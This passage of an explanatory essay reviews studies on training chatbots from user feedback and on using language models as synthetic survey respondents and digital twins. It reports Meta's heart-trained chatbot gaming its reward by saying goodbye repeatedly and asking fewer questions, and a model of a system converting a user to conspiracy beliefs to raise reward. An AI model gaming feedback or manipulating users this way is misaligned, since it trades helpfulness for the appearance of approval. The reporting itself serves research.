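In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, such as rephrasing a request or correcting a mistake. But when they prompted a language model to find this feedback, it caught only 36%, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

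*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Of these, 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% contained complaints or corrections, and 1% contained praise. Liu and colleagues found feedback more often, probably because they counted subtler signs. When Peng and colleagues checked a sample of the messages without explicit feedback, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. A user who changes the subject may have got what they needed or given up. There is even less evidence when people leave without replying. In one set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations, some 6,000 ended after a single answer.

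Clear feedback can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and Peng and colleagues found that users complained about justified refusals. Peng's team used 186,000 labelled examples to train a reward model, which scores answers so that a chatbot can learn to give better ones. Only 572 of the labels, about 0.3%, treated a justified refusal as a bad answer. When the researchers left those labels uncorrected, a small version of the reward model rightly preferred a refusal in 28.5% of cases, down from 90.4%. They found the 572 by having another language model judge which refusals were justified, since the complaints alone could not show this.

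With the corrections, the larger reward model did about as well as conventional ones trained on people's comparisons of answers, and better on a test designed to mislead models with style and length. The same amount of data gave better results when it came from more users.

### Is the signal noisy, or the test?

Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training. Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about, had a stronger model write new ones either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained small models on the results. One model trained on WildChat conversations scored 6.86 on a test of short questions when the rewrites used the complaints, and 6.38 when they did not. But on a test of longer and harder questions, using the complaints lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4.

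In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) got better results by having a model reassess its answers in light of the user's reply. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no", but the model answers with a full sentence and the user complains. The algorithm compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer before and after seeing the complaint. The extra words are less likely after the complaint, so training makes the model less inclined to write them next time. After training on 14,000 conversations, one small model's score on a standard test of helpful answers rose from 49.3 to 51.9. A smaller model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but it got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems.

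Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful but the tests of its value are flawed. They asked models to improve answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem the user had raised in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. Researchers often have another language model judge which of two answers is better. When only the large model's answer with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time.

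If this is right, earlier studies that relied on such judges, including Liu and colleagues', probably underestimated the value of feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its results agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. In a second experiment, they planted errors in good answers and checked whether the models corrected them. This evidence is firmer because agreement with humans was high. Feedback raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%.

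They also found that only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, most people who want a pasta recipe don't need it to be vegan. One solution is to learn about each user separately. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements for individual users from a method that draws on their past conversations.

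### The chatbot that said goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried to learn from the hearts that users can add to its chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained versions of the chatbot to earn them while staying helpful and safe.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the chatbot that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary one. It was also more cheerful, but its helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert annotators' judgements, fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

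The chatbot also learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary chatbot.

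### When the system changes what people want

The chatbot learned to create situations in which people give hearts, but a system could also change the people themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this by replacing the single reward function R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ, and therefore how the person judges what the AI does next.

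In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of +100. Showing him three earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns nothing. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's rewards as he experiences them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

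Designers could instead have the system judge everything by Bob's original preferences. That protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing, and draw him back in if he ever loses interest. A system that plans only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob, but it would show people clickbait, because it doesn't consider the loss of trust that comes later.

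Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either allows influence that most people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. The strictest definition lets the AI act only if its plan is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might come to have. Under this definition, the AI in Bob's case can do nothing.

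These invented examples show that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not how often real systems succeed. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side for up to three months. That is reassuring about direct effects on users, but the experiment couldn't test whether an algorithm changes what everybody posts by rewarding some posts over others.

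### What separates the successes from the failures?

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since Twitter and Meta had plenty. Three other conditions fit the cases better.

| What the system learns from | Has the user said what they are trying to do? | When would they notice a bad result? | Could the system get the same signal without helping them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route driven | Yes, by entering a destination | During the trip | Hardly |
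| Time spent on a feed | No | Perhaps never | Yes, with posts that tempt or infuriate them |
| A correction to a chatbot | Yes, in the original request | Often at once | Not easily, though it could avoid corrections by hiding its mistakes |
| A heart on a message | Sometimes | It depends on the topic | Yes, by saying goodbye |

These conditions can vary within a single service. When code from a chatbot crashes, the programmer will send back the error message, which is reliable evidence that the answer was wrong. Someone who asks about a pension may not discover a mistake for twenty years, so their thanks show little except that the answer sounded good.

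Checking a system's predictions against more behaviour won't reveal that a condition is missing. Meta's reward model predicted how many hearts each of ten versions of the chatbot would get, and its predictions correlated with the live results at 0.95. Han and colleagues needed a separate measure of helpfulness, based on asking people to compare answers, to tell that training the chatbot to get more hearts had made it less helpful.

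## Can a language model predict what a population prefers?

Google and Meta learned from people whose behaviour they could record. An AI that acts for everyone would also need information about what the people it can't observe want, and a language model may already have learned a good deal about that from its training text.

A language model learns by predicting the next word. It can better predict how someone will finish the sentence "I turned down the promotion because" if it has learned which reasons people give and how often. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also reveal what they value in obituaries, novels and online threads about career regrets. These texts show which lives people envy or pity and which trade-offs they consider fair. This evidence is indirect, because hardly any of the writers were trying to tell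 an AI what they want.

But the training text also contains many opinion polls. A model that gets the president's approval rating right may only be repeating a number from that text, which pollsters found by asking people. The most convincing tests therefore use questions whose answers nobody had published when the model was tested.

### How researchers make a synthetic sample

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a person of a given description would. Researchers write a description, such as "a 62-year-old retired nurse who lives in rural Ohio and goes to church every week". They give it to the model with a survey question and record either the model's answer or the probability it assigns to each option. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions.

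Then they weight the answers so that the sample matches the population. If half of the synthetic respondents are graduates but only a third of the population are, each graduate's answer counts for 0.33/0.5, or two-thirds of an answer, and everyone else's counts for one and a third. Pollsters correct samples of real people in the same way.

*Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle and colleagues, started much of the research on "silicon sampling," a name that the online introduction *Synthetic respondents* credits to them. The polling firm Verasight describes their method in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The researchers wrote descriptions of thousands of people who had taken part in a long-running academic survey of American voters, then asked a language model how each person had voted. The model's answers were right 90% of the time. Votes are among the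 easiest choices to predict, though, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for it.

The aim of a synthetic sample is usually to get the proportions right for a group, not to predict what any one member would say. (Researchers also build digital twins of particular people, which raise problems of their own.)

### Choosing between two lives

The strongest evidence that a model can predict what a population prefers comes from Abdel Haq and colleagues, who asked Americans to choose between pairs of stories about completed lives. In a published sample story that was not used in the study, Mia grows up in Tennessee playing folk music with her father and brothers. She forms a band with her brothers, spends much of her tour earnings on cowboy boots, never marries, and dies of meningitis. The study used 28 other stories, and the researchers varied their details at random. The main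 character might die at any age from 60 to 90, with a household income up to a third higher or lower than a typical figure for the job. Some versions mentioned hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours.

The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match the adult population. Each choice was between two lives, and people picked the one they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. They tested one version that had to choose immediately and another that could reason first. They collected the model's choices before publishing any of the human results, so it could not have had access to them.

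The table shows how often different predictors agreed with a person's choice. The percentages follow from the correlations, because people chose each story about half the time.

| Predictor | Correlation with the person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person who saw the same pair | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, choosing at once | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

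GPT-5.4 is better than a stranger at predicting which life a person would choose. Asking the person is better still, even though people contradict themselves about a quarter of the time.

### Is the model just more consistent?

GPT-5.4 might predict people better than other people do only because its answers are less random. To check, Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that each person answers at random with some probability *r* and otherwise follows their true preference. Two answers from the same person then have a correlation of (1 − r)². The observed correlation of 0.49 implies that people answer at random about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 does so about 9% of the time when it chooses immediately.

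Based on these figures, if nobody answered at random, the correlation between two people would be 0.217/(0.70 × 0.70), or about 0.44. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person would be 0.326/(0.70 × 0.91), or about 0.51, so the model would still have an advantage.

That advantage comes from siding with the majority. The researchers estimate that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer one of the two lives and 20% prefer the other. With an 80–20 split, two people chosen at random agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular life agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Consistency alone can't achieve this, because a perfectly consistent model that knew nothing about people's preferences would agree with them only half the time.

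The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly infers what the majority prefers 86% of the time, or 92% when it reasons first. The 86% is the ratio of GPT-5.4's actual correlation with people's choices to 0.38, the correlation expected from a model that was equally noisy but always recognised the majority's preference. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the data can't rule out that the model is always right about the majority, or that it is right only about two-thirds of the time.

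### What is a longer life worth?

An AI that made decisions for a population would also need to know how much of one good thing people would give up for another. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly people's choices responded to a longer life and to a higher income, then divided the first by the second to get how much income people would give up for a longer life. Random answers weaken both responses by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio.

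When GPT-5.4 chose immediately, it responded 1.27 times as strongly as people did to income, 1.84 times as strongly to length of life, and 0.87 times as strongly to hardship at work. Relative to income, it therefore valued a longer life 1.45 times as much as people did (1.84/1.27) and avoiding hardship at work 0.69 times as much (0.87/1.27). Both values are within 50% of the human ones, and the differences could be due to chance.

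GPT-5.4 also gave higher valuations to the stories that people found more attractive, setting aside the details that varied at random. Across the 28 stories, the human valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's.

Reasoning made the model better at predicting people's choices but worse at estimating how much they value each part of a choice. With reasoning, it valued a longer life at more than twice the human figure, a difference too large to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on whatever stands out in a story, while trading off income against years of life may depend more on intuition. A government that used the model's answers with reasoning to decide how much to spend on safer roads would spend far more than its citizens' own choices supported.

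Some of the model's choices also depended on the order of the two stories, which nobody values. The order influenced people slightly, but it influenced GPT-5.4 about five times as strongly, and in the opposite direction, when the model chose immediately. The researchers randomised the order, so this didn't bias the valuations, but it could easily distort a single decision.

The model had learned more about typical Americans than about different kinds of American. Giving it a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve the match, and neither did adding the respondent's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and work. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that their study can't establish whether a model can reveal what particular individuals prefer, and that they can't be certain the model has learned people's preferences instead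 of biases that look like preferences. For example, if people reading about a life pay too much attention to how it ended, a model with the same bias will match their choices well.

### Two polling organisations try it

Pew Research Center's results were much less encouraging. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026) compared high-quality polls with synthetic surveys that used digital twins. The synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the study, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (2026), found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

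These findings are compatible with the life-story results because the two studies test different abilities. If 65% of people support a policy and the model predicts 95%, it identifies the majority correctly but is off by 30 percentage points. That might be good enough for an AI choosing one policy for everyone, but it would badly mislead an AI that had to notice when a third of the population objected.

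Verasight tested its own method on the US Senate elections of November 2026. It began with a table that divided the population into 21 million kinds of people, and adjusted the table to fit the results of the 2024 election and Pew's figures on party loyalty. It then drew 1,000 descriptions of people from the table for each of 14 states, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. Verasight finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model's training data could not have included the results. The firm sells surveys of real people and would benefit if synthetic surveys did badly, but committing to the forecasts in advance makes the comparison more credible.

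| | Synthetic forecast | Average of real polls on the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The synthetic forecast did worse than the real polls, which were not very accurate either. The square of the typical error equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the remaining error. Without the lean, the typical error would be about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and 5.1 for the polls. Much of the difference therefore came from an error that the synthetic forecast made in the same direction nearly everywhere, like the error *b* in the estimates of how much people value late-night snacks. Drawing a million descriptions instead of a thousand would not have reduced this error.

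Repeating a synthetic survey is also a poor check on its accuracy. Jahn and colleagues surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples could become good at reproducing their own results without matching the human results equally well. Older models sometimes failed to reproduce even their own results. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that small changes in wording altered the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

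### Twenty datasets and one score

A single election or set of life stories might happen to be especially easy or hard for language models to predict. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions range from moral dilemmas and economic gambles to how funny a joke is. For each question, a model has to predict what share of a given group chose each answer.

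The score compares the model's prediction with a guess that every answer is equally popular:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from equal guess to people)

The distance is the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. For example, if people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, an equal guess of 33.3% each is 36.7 points away. A model that predicts 48%, 32% and 20% is 22 points away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 22/36.7) = 40. (In practice, the second distance is an average over the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split.)

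The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the equal guess. The score doesn't show whether a model predicts too much disagreement or too little. In the example, a prediction of 92%, 6% and 2% would also score 40, because it is 22 points off in the other direction.

Larger models generally did better, although each further gain required multiplying the model's size. Models that scored higher on a test of knowledge and reasoning also did better, with a correlation of 0.94. But letting a model reason for longer didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with extra reasoning. Models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups, especially religious and ideological ones.

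### Why synthetic people agree too much

Real people give more varied answers than most synthetic samples do. Verasight reports that Bisbee and colleagues found far less variation in ChatGPT's answers than in those of the real respondents whose descriptions it was given. Synthetic respondents also rarely say they have no opinion. In the results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), about 3% of people said "don't know", and the models almost never did. Models can miss substantive answers too. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* flags options that more than 5% of people chose (5% of American adults is about 13 million people) but the model chose less than 1% of the time.

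This is partly because companies turn language models into helpful chatbots by training them to give answers that people rate highly. Before that step, a model trained on text from many people who disagree may reproduce their disagreement fairly well.

Suppose 60% of people answer a question with A and 40% with B, and a model gives the two answers in the same proportions. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the value of A exceeds that of B by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. A chatbot trained only to maximise this value would always answer A. Companies usually limit the change by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is the size of the penalty, the optimal chatbot multiplies the original odds of A by exp(0.405/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 86, so it answers A 99% of the time. That's reasonable for an assistant that has to give one answer, but a poll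 based on its answers would greatly underestimate how many people choose B.

Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. The training helps a model interpret the task but makes its answers less varied. Large models still predicted better overall after the training. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, scored 13.3 before it and 27.6 after. One remedy is to have a trained model state percentages for the whole group, which Hu and colleagues found worked substantially better than reading them off from the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

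Narrow answers can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 60% of young people and 40% of old people support a new tram line. If every synthetic respondent gives the most likely answer for their group, all the young ones will support it and all the old ones will oppose it. The gap grows from 20 points to 100. But if the groups are equally large, overall support is still 50%, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

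Verasight found the opposite in the Senate races, where the synthetic voters understated the differences between demographic groups. This may be because Verasight recorded the probability of each vote instead of a single answer, so a description that made someone 60% likely to vote Democratic counted as 0.6 of a Democratic vote. That prevents the exaggeration in the tram example, but the probabilities can still be wrong. A model that can't determine how much age matters, for example, may give young and old voters similar probabilities.

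### Good averages and bad groups

Errors in different groups can also cancel out when there is no exaggeration. Suppose a town with 900 drivers and 100 non-drivers is considering turning a bus lane into parking.

| | Real support | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 drivers | 60% | 57% | −3 points |
| 100 non-drivers | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Everyone | 55% | 55.3% | +0.3 points |

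The overall error is the sum of each group's error multiplied by its share of the population, or 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 30 = 0.3. The model would look excellent to anyone who checked only the total, even though it failed to predict that nearly everyone who depends on the bus opposes the plan.

Verasight's surveys show a similar pattern. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff found that synthetic answers to frequently asked political questions were within four points of the real ones, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30. Morris's earlier *Synthetic Sampling Report* (2025) found an average error of 8 points for demographic subgroups. FlowingData reports that the error on disapproval of Donald Trump was as large as 15 points for Black respondents.

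The largest of these errors may partly come from sampling error in the human surveys. A survey of 2,000 people might include only 50 members of a small ethnic group, and a poll of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. But sampling error can't explain all the failures. It would affect all groups of the same size equally, so it wouldn't make models consistently worse at representing some of them. Pew Research Center, summarising earlier studies, reports that AI estimates have more trouble with Republican views than with Democratic ones, and there are tens of millions of Republicans, so surveys usually include many of them.

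When a system is meant to act for everyone, its errors about small groups often do the most harm. A majority's preferences are usually easy to find out in other ways, and politicians and businesses already have good reasons to attend to them. An AI could do the most good by noticing the people whom politicians and businesses overlook, but it can't do that if it infers their preferences from what is typical of everyone else.

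### Which questions can a model answer?

Models do best on questions that people have discussed many times. In 2026, Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested the strongest synthetic survey the firm could build. The survey was about 2 points off on often-polled political questions and up to 12.8 points off on newer ones. It was much less accurate for supporters of each party than overall. Verasight concludes that synthetic samples are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

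A model also predicts opinions better when they are stable, because its training text ends at some date and doesn't show how people have changed their minds since then. In the Senate races, Verasight's errors were largest for the people whose past behavior is least useful for predicting what they will do next: young people, independents who didn't lean towards either party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

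Language models are well suited to predicting preferences about whole lives, because people have written about money, work and early death for centuries and their basic preferences about them probably change slowly. Abdel Haq and colleagues also compared the model with the average of thousands of people, so individual differences mattered little. A question such as whether a town should close its only swimming pool to pay for a new clinic has none of these advantages. Few people outside the town have written about it, opinions may change after one public meeting, and the people who swim there every morning matter more to the decision than an equal number of other residents.

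Newer models have improved less at predicting what a population prefers than at most other things. In Verasight's tests, the error on the most familiar political questions fell from around 4 points in 2025, when the tests began, to around 2 points in 2026, but the firm had also improved its method and found that switching to newer models didn't help. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, another Verasight study, found that moving to GPT-5 with reasoning and adding more background about each person didn't reliably improve accuracy either. In the life-story study, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, gave results broadly similar to GPT-5.4's, although two small models did worse.

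Current models are far ahead of the best one tested in SimBench, and scores there rose with knowledge, so they would probably score above 40.8. But the Senate forecasts used a much newer model and still had larger errors than the polls. Greater intelligence is likely to help most where the answer is already implicit in what people have written. A more intelligent model still can't work out how people in Ohio feel about something that happened last week if its training data ended a year ago.

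## Can a simulation speak for one person, or for someone who left no record?

An AI that helps one person can't rely on averages. If 80% of patients would choose surgery over tablets, the AI still has to work out whether this patient is among the other 20%. Researchers attempt this with a digital twin, which they make by giving a language model a large amount of data about one real person and telling it to answer as that person would.

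The best-known attempt had encouraging results. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked about their life story and their views on subjects such as policing. To simulate a participant's answer to a new question, the researchers gave a language model the question and the full interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words.

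The people and their twins then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a decades-old survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), Joon Sung Park compared this to a good friend or a therapist predicting someone's answers.

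### What "85% as accurate" means

The 85% is a relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = how often the twin matches the person / how often the person matches their own earlier answers

The twins matched people's answers 68.85% of the time, so nearly a third of the twins' answers were wrong. People matched their own answers 81.25% of the time, and dividing the first rate by the second gives the twins a relative accuracy of 0.85.

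Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since no twin can predict an answer that the person gives on a whim, but it raises the scores of bad predictions as well as good ones. The questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would be right 27% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 33%. A 2026 revision of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, includes a more demanding baseline, which is to predict the most common answer to each question for everybody. The last column of the table shows how far each method gets from that baseline towards people's own consistency.

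| Basis for the prediction | Raw accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Basic demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about the individual already has a relative accuracy of 75%. Adding the person's interview still closes half of the remaining gap, while adding their demographics closes almost none of it.

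Relative accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten. Two of their answers will match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A twin that always answers "yes" will match them 90% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 90 / 82, or about 110%. This means a twin at 92% is further from perfect than it sounds.

Switching to a far more capable model raised the relative accuracy with interviews alone only from 85% to 87%, and the comparison is rough because the revision left out 27 questions that were too similar to ones in the interview. The limit seems to be what the transcripts contain. Park and colleagues found that interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four more. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For the other half,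 even a very capable model has to rely on what similar people think.

The interviews didn't help predict people's choices in five games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on what data they had. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves without showing what they do when money or their reputation is at stake. Among other remedies, they propose adding records of people's behaviour, which supports watching people as well as listening to them.

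Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They had designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Five hundred answers, and little to show for them

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reached a much less hopeful conclusion. (This is a different Peng from the one behind WildReward.) The study used twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic choices and background, over nearly two and a half hours on average. An earlier test of these twins had reported a relative accuracy of 88%.

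The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies measured 164 outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms and whether they would share a misleading news story. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt, went through the same studies.

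They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
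|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

When the model already had 14 basic facts about a person, adding hundreds of that person's answers to other questions raised its accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The added answers did raise the correlation between the simulated and real answers, but only to about 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve, a simulation with that correlation places a person on the correct side of the average about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

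A simulation can get better at ranking people without getting more accurate about each of them. Imagine two women of the same age and background who rate their sense of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one, so the twins are no more accurate than the model, but they put the women in the right order. This is why Peng and colleagues think twins are more useful for sorting people, for instance by how receptive they would be to a policy, than for finding out what any one of them thinks of it.

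### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers correlated. Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with their twin's across questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared across people. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 7, 4 and 1, Ben answers them with 5, 4 and 3, and both their twins answer 6, 4 and 2. Across questions, each twin correlates perfectly with its person, because everyone's answers fall in equal steps from the first question to the third. Across people, there is no correlation, because the twins are identical.

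Park and colleagues found that simulations given only people's demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with those people's scores on five personality traits. But the simulations' average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if they had predicted the average score for everyone.

The choice of measure can't explain everything, though. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. They measured correlation across people, as Peng and colleagues did, and their best result was 0.590, enough to predict whether someone is above or below average about 70% of the time. The main reason for the gap is probably that their test questions came from the same panel as the data behind the twins, while Peng and colleagues designed many of their studies to be unlike anything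 the twins had seen. Even in Peng and colleagues' study, the correlation reached 0.555 for how much people felt they lacked control, which is close to what personality tests ask about.

A simulation of a person can often fill in a missing answer on a familiar subject, but its predictions get much worse as the subject moves away from what the person has already discussed. An AI acting for everyone would mostly need answers on subjects people haven't discussed. It can usually look up whether someone owns a car, but it would have to predict how they would feel about a world where nobody needs to work.

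Peng and colleagues found little sign that better models help with unfamiliar subjects. They tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 with additional training on the participants' data, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that those 500 answers don't contain much information about what people will do in a new situation, even though psychologists and economists had spent decades refining the questions.

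### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found patterns in the twins' errors and sorted these patterns into five distortions. Park and colleagues then tested for similar patterns in their own data, comparing simulations based on demographics with ones based on interviews and surveys.

| Distortion | What Peng and colleagues found | What Park and colleagues found with richer data |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes | Variation rose from 70% to 87% of the human level |
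| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew only demographics than to the person's own | Simulations agreed with the person slightly more often than with the stereotype |
| Unequal representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views | The accuracy gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points |
| Ideological bias | Twins trusted people more, minded algorithmic hiring less and were keener to pay tax for healthcare | Almost no lean to left or right with either kind of data |
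| Too much rationality | Twins knew facts that people didn't, and fell for fewer of the usual biases | No improvement |

The twins did worse for people with little money or schooling and for those with strong political views.

The twins were more rational than people, with one exception. People who are enrolled in something automatically tend to stay enrolled. The twins showed this bias strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one, presumably because the model's training text included the famous version. A researcher who tested twins only on well-known experiments would wrongly conclude that they share human biases.

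Matching a population doesn't show that each simulated person is right, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, just as errors about groups can. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes this point about simulated respondents in general. If 60 out of 100 people support a plan and so do 60 of their twins, as many as 80 of the twins could still be wrong about their person.

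Rich data reduces most of these distortions, but people have to provide it. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. At that price, building a twin of everyone alive would cost about $500 billion, and it would mean asking everybody.

### Eight billion records

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper way to simulate a population as large as the world's. Its system tests chatbots, websites and other digital products on simulated users. It has 8.3 billion records, none of which is meant to represent a particular living person. The records describe the simulated users with 1,290 attributes, from age and primary language to risk tolerance and interest in knitting.

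The team released about a million of these records, of which 599,847 are "human-grounded", meaning that they were taken, by a program or a survey, from information about a real person. More than half of those come from Wikipedia biographies. Another 113,120 come from a survey of software developers, 97,915 from the review histories of Amazon customers and 63,532 from the General Social Survey. The rest come from two smaller sources, including 355 volunteers who filled in the team's own questionnaire. A subsistence farmer is unlikely to be in any of these groups.

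The other 400,000, and presumably nearly all of the 8.3 billion, are synthetic. A program builds each one by choosing one attribute at a time, starting with basic ones such as age and region. For each later attribute, it gives every possible value a score:

score = share of the whole population with this value × adjustment for what the program has already chosen × 1 if the combination is possible, or 0 if it isn't

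The program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a value at random. Suppose it has already chosen English as someone's primary language and North America as their region, and now has to choose how well they speak English. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| English proficiency | Share of population | Adjustment | Possible? | Score | Probability |
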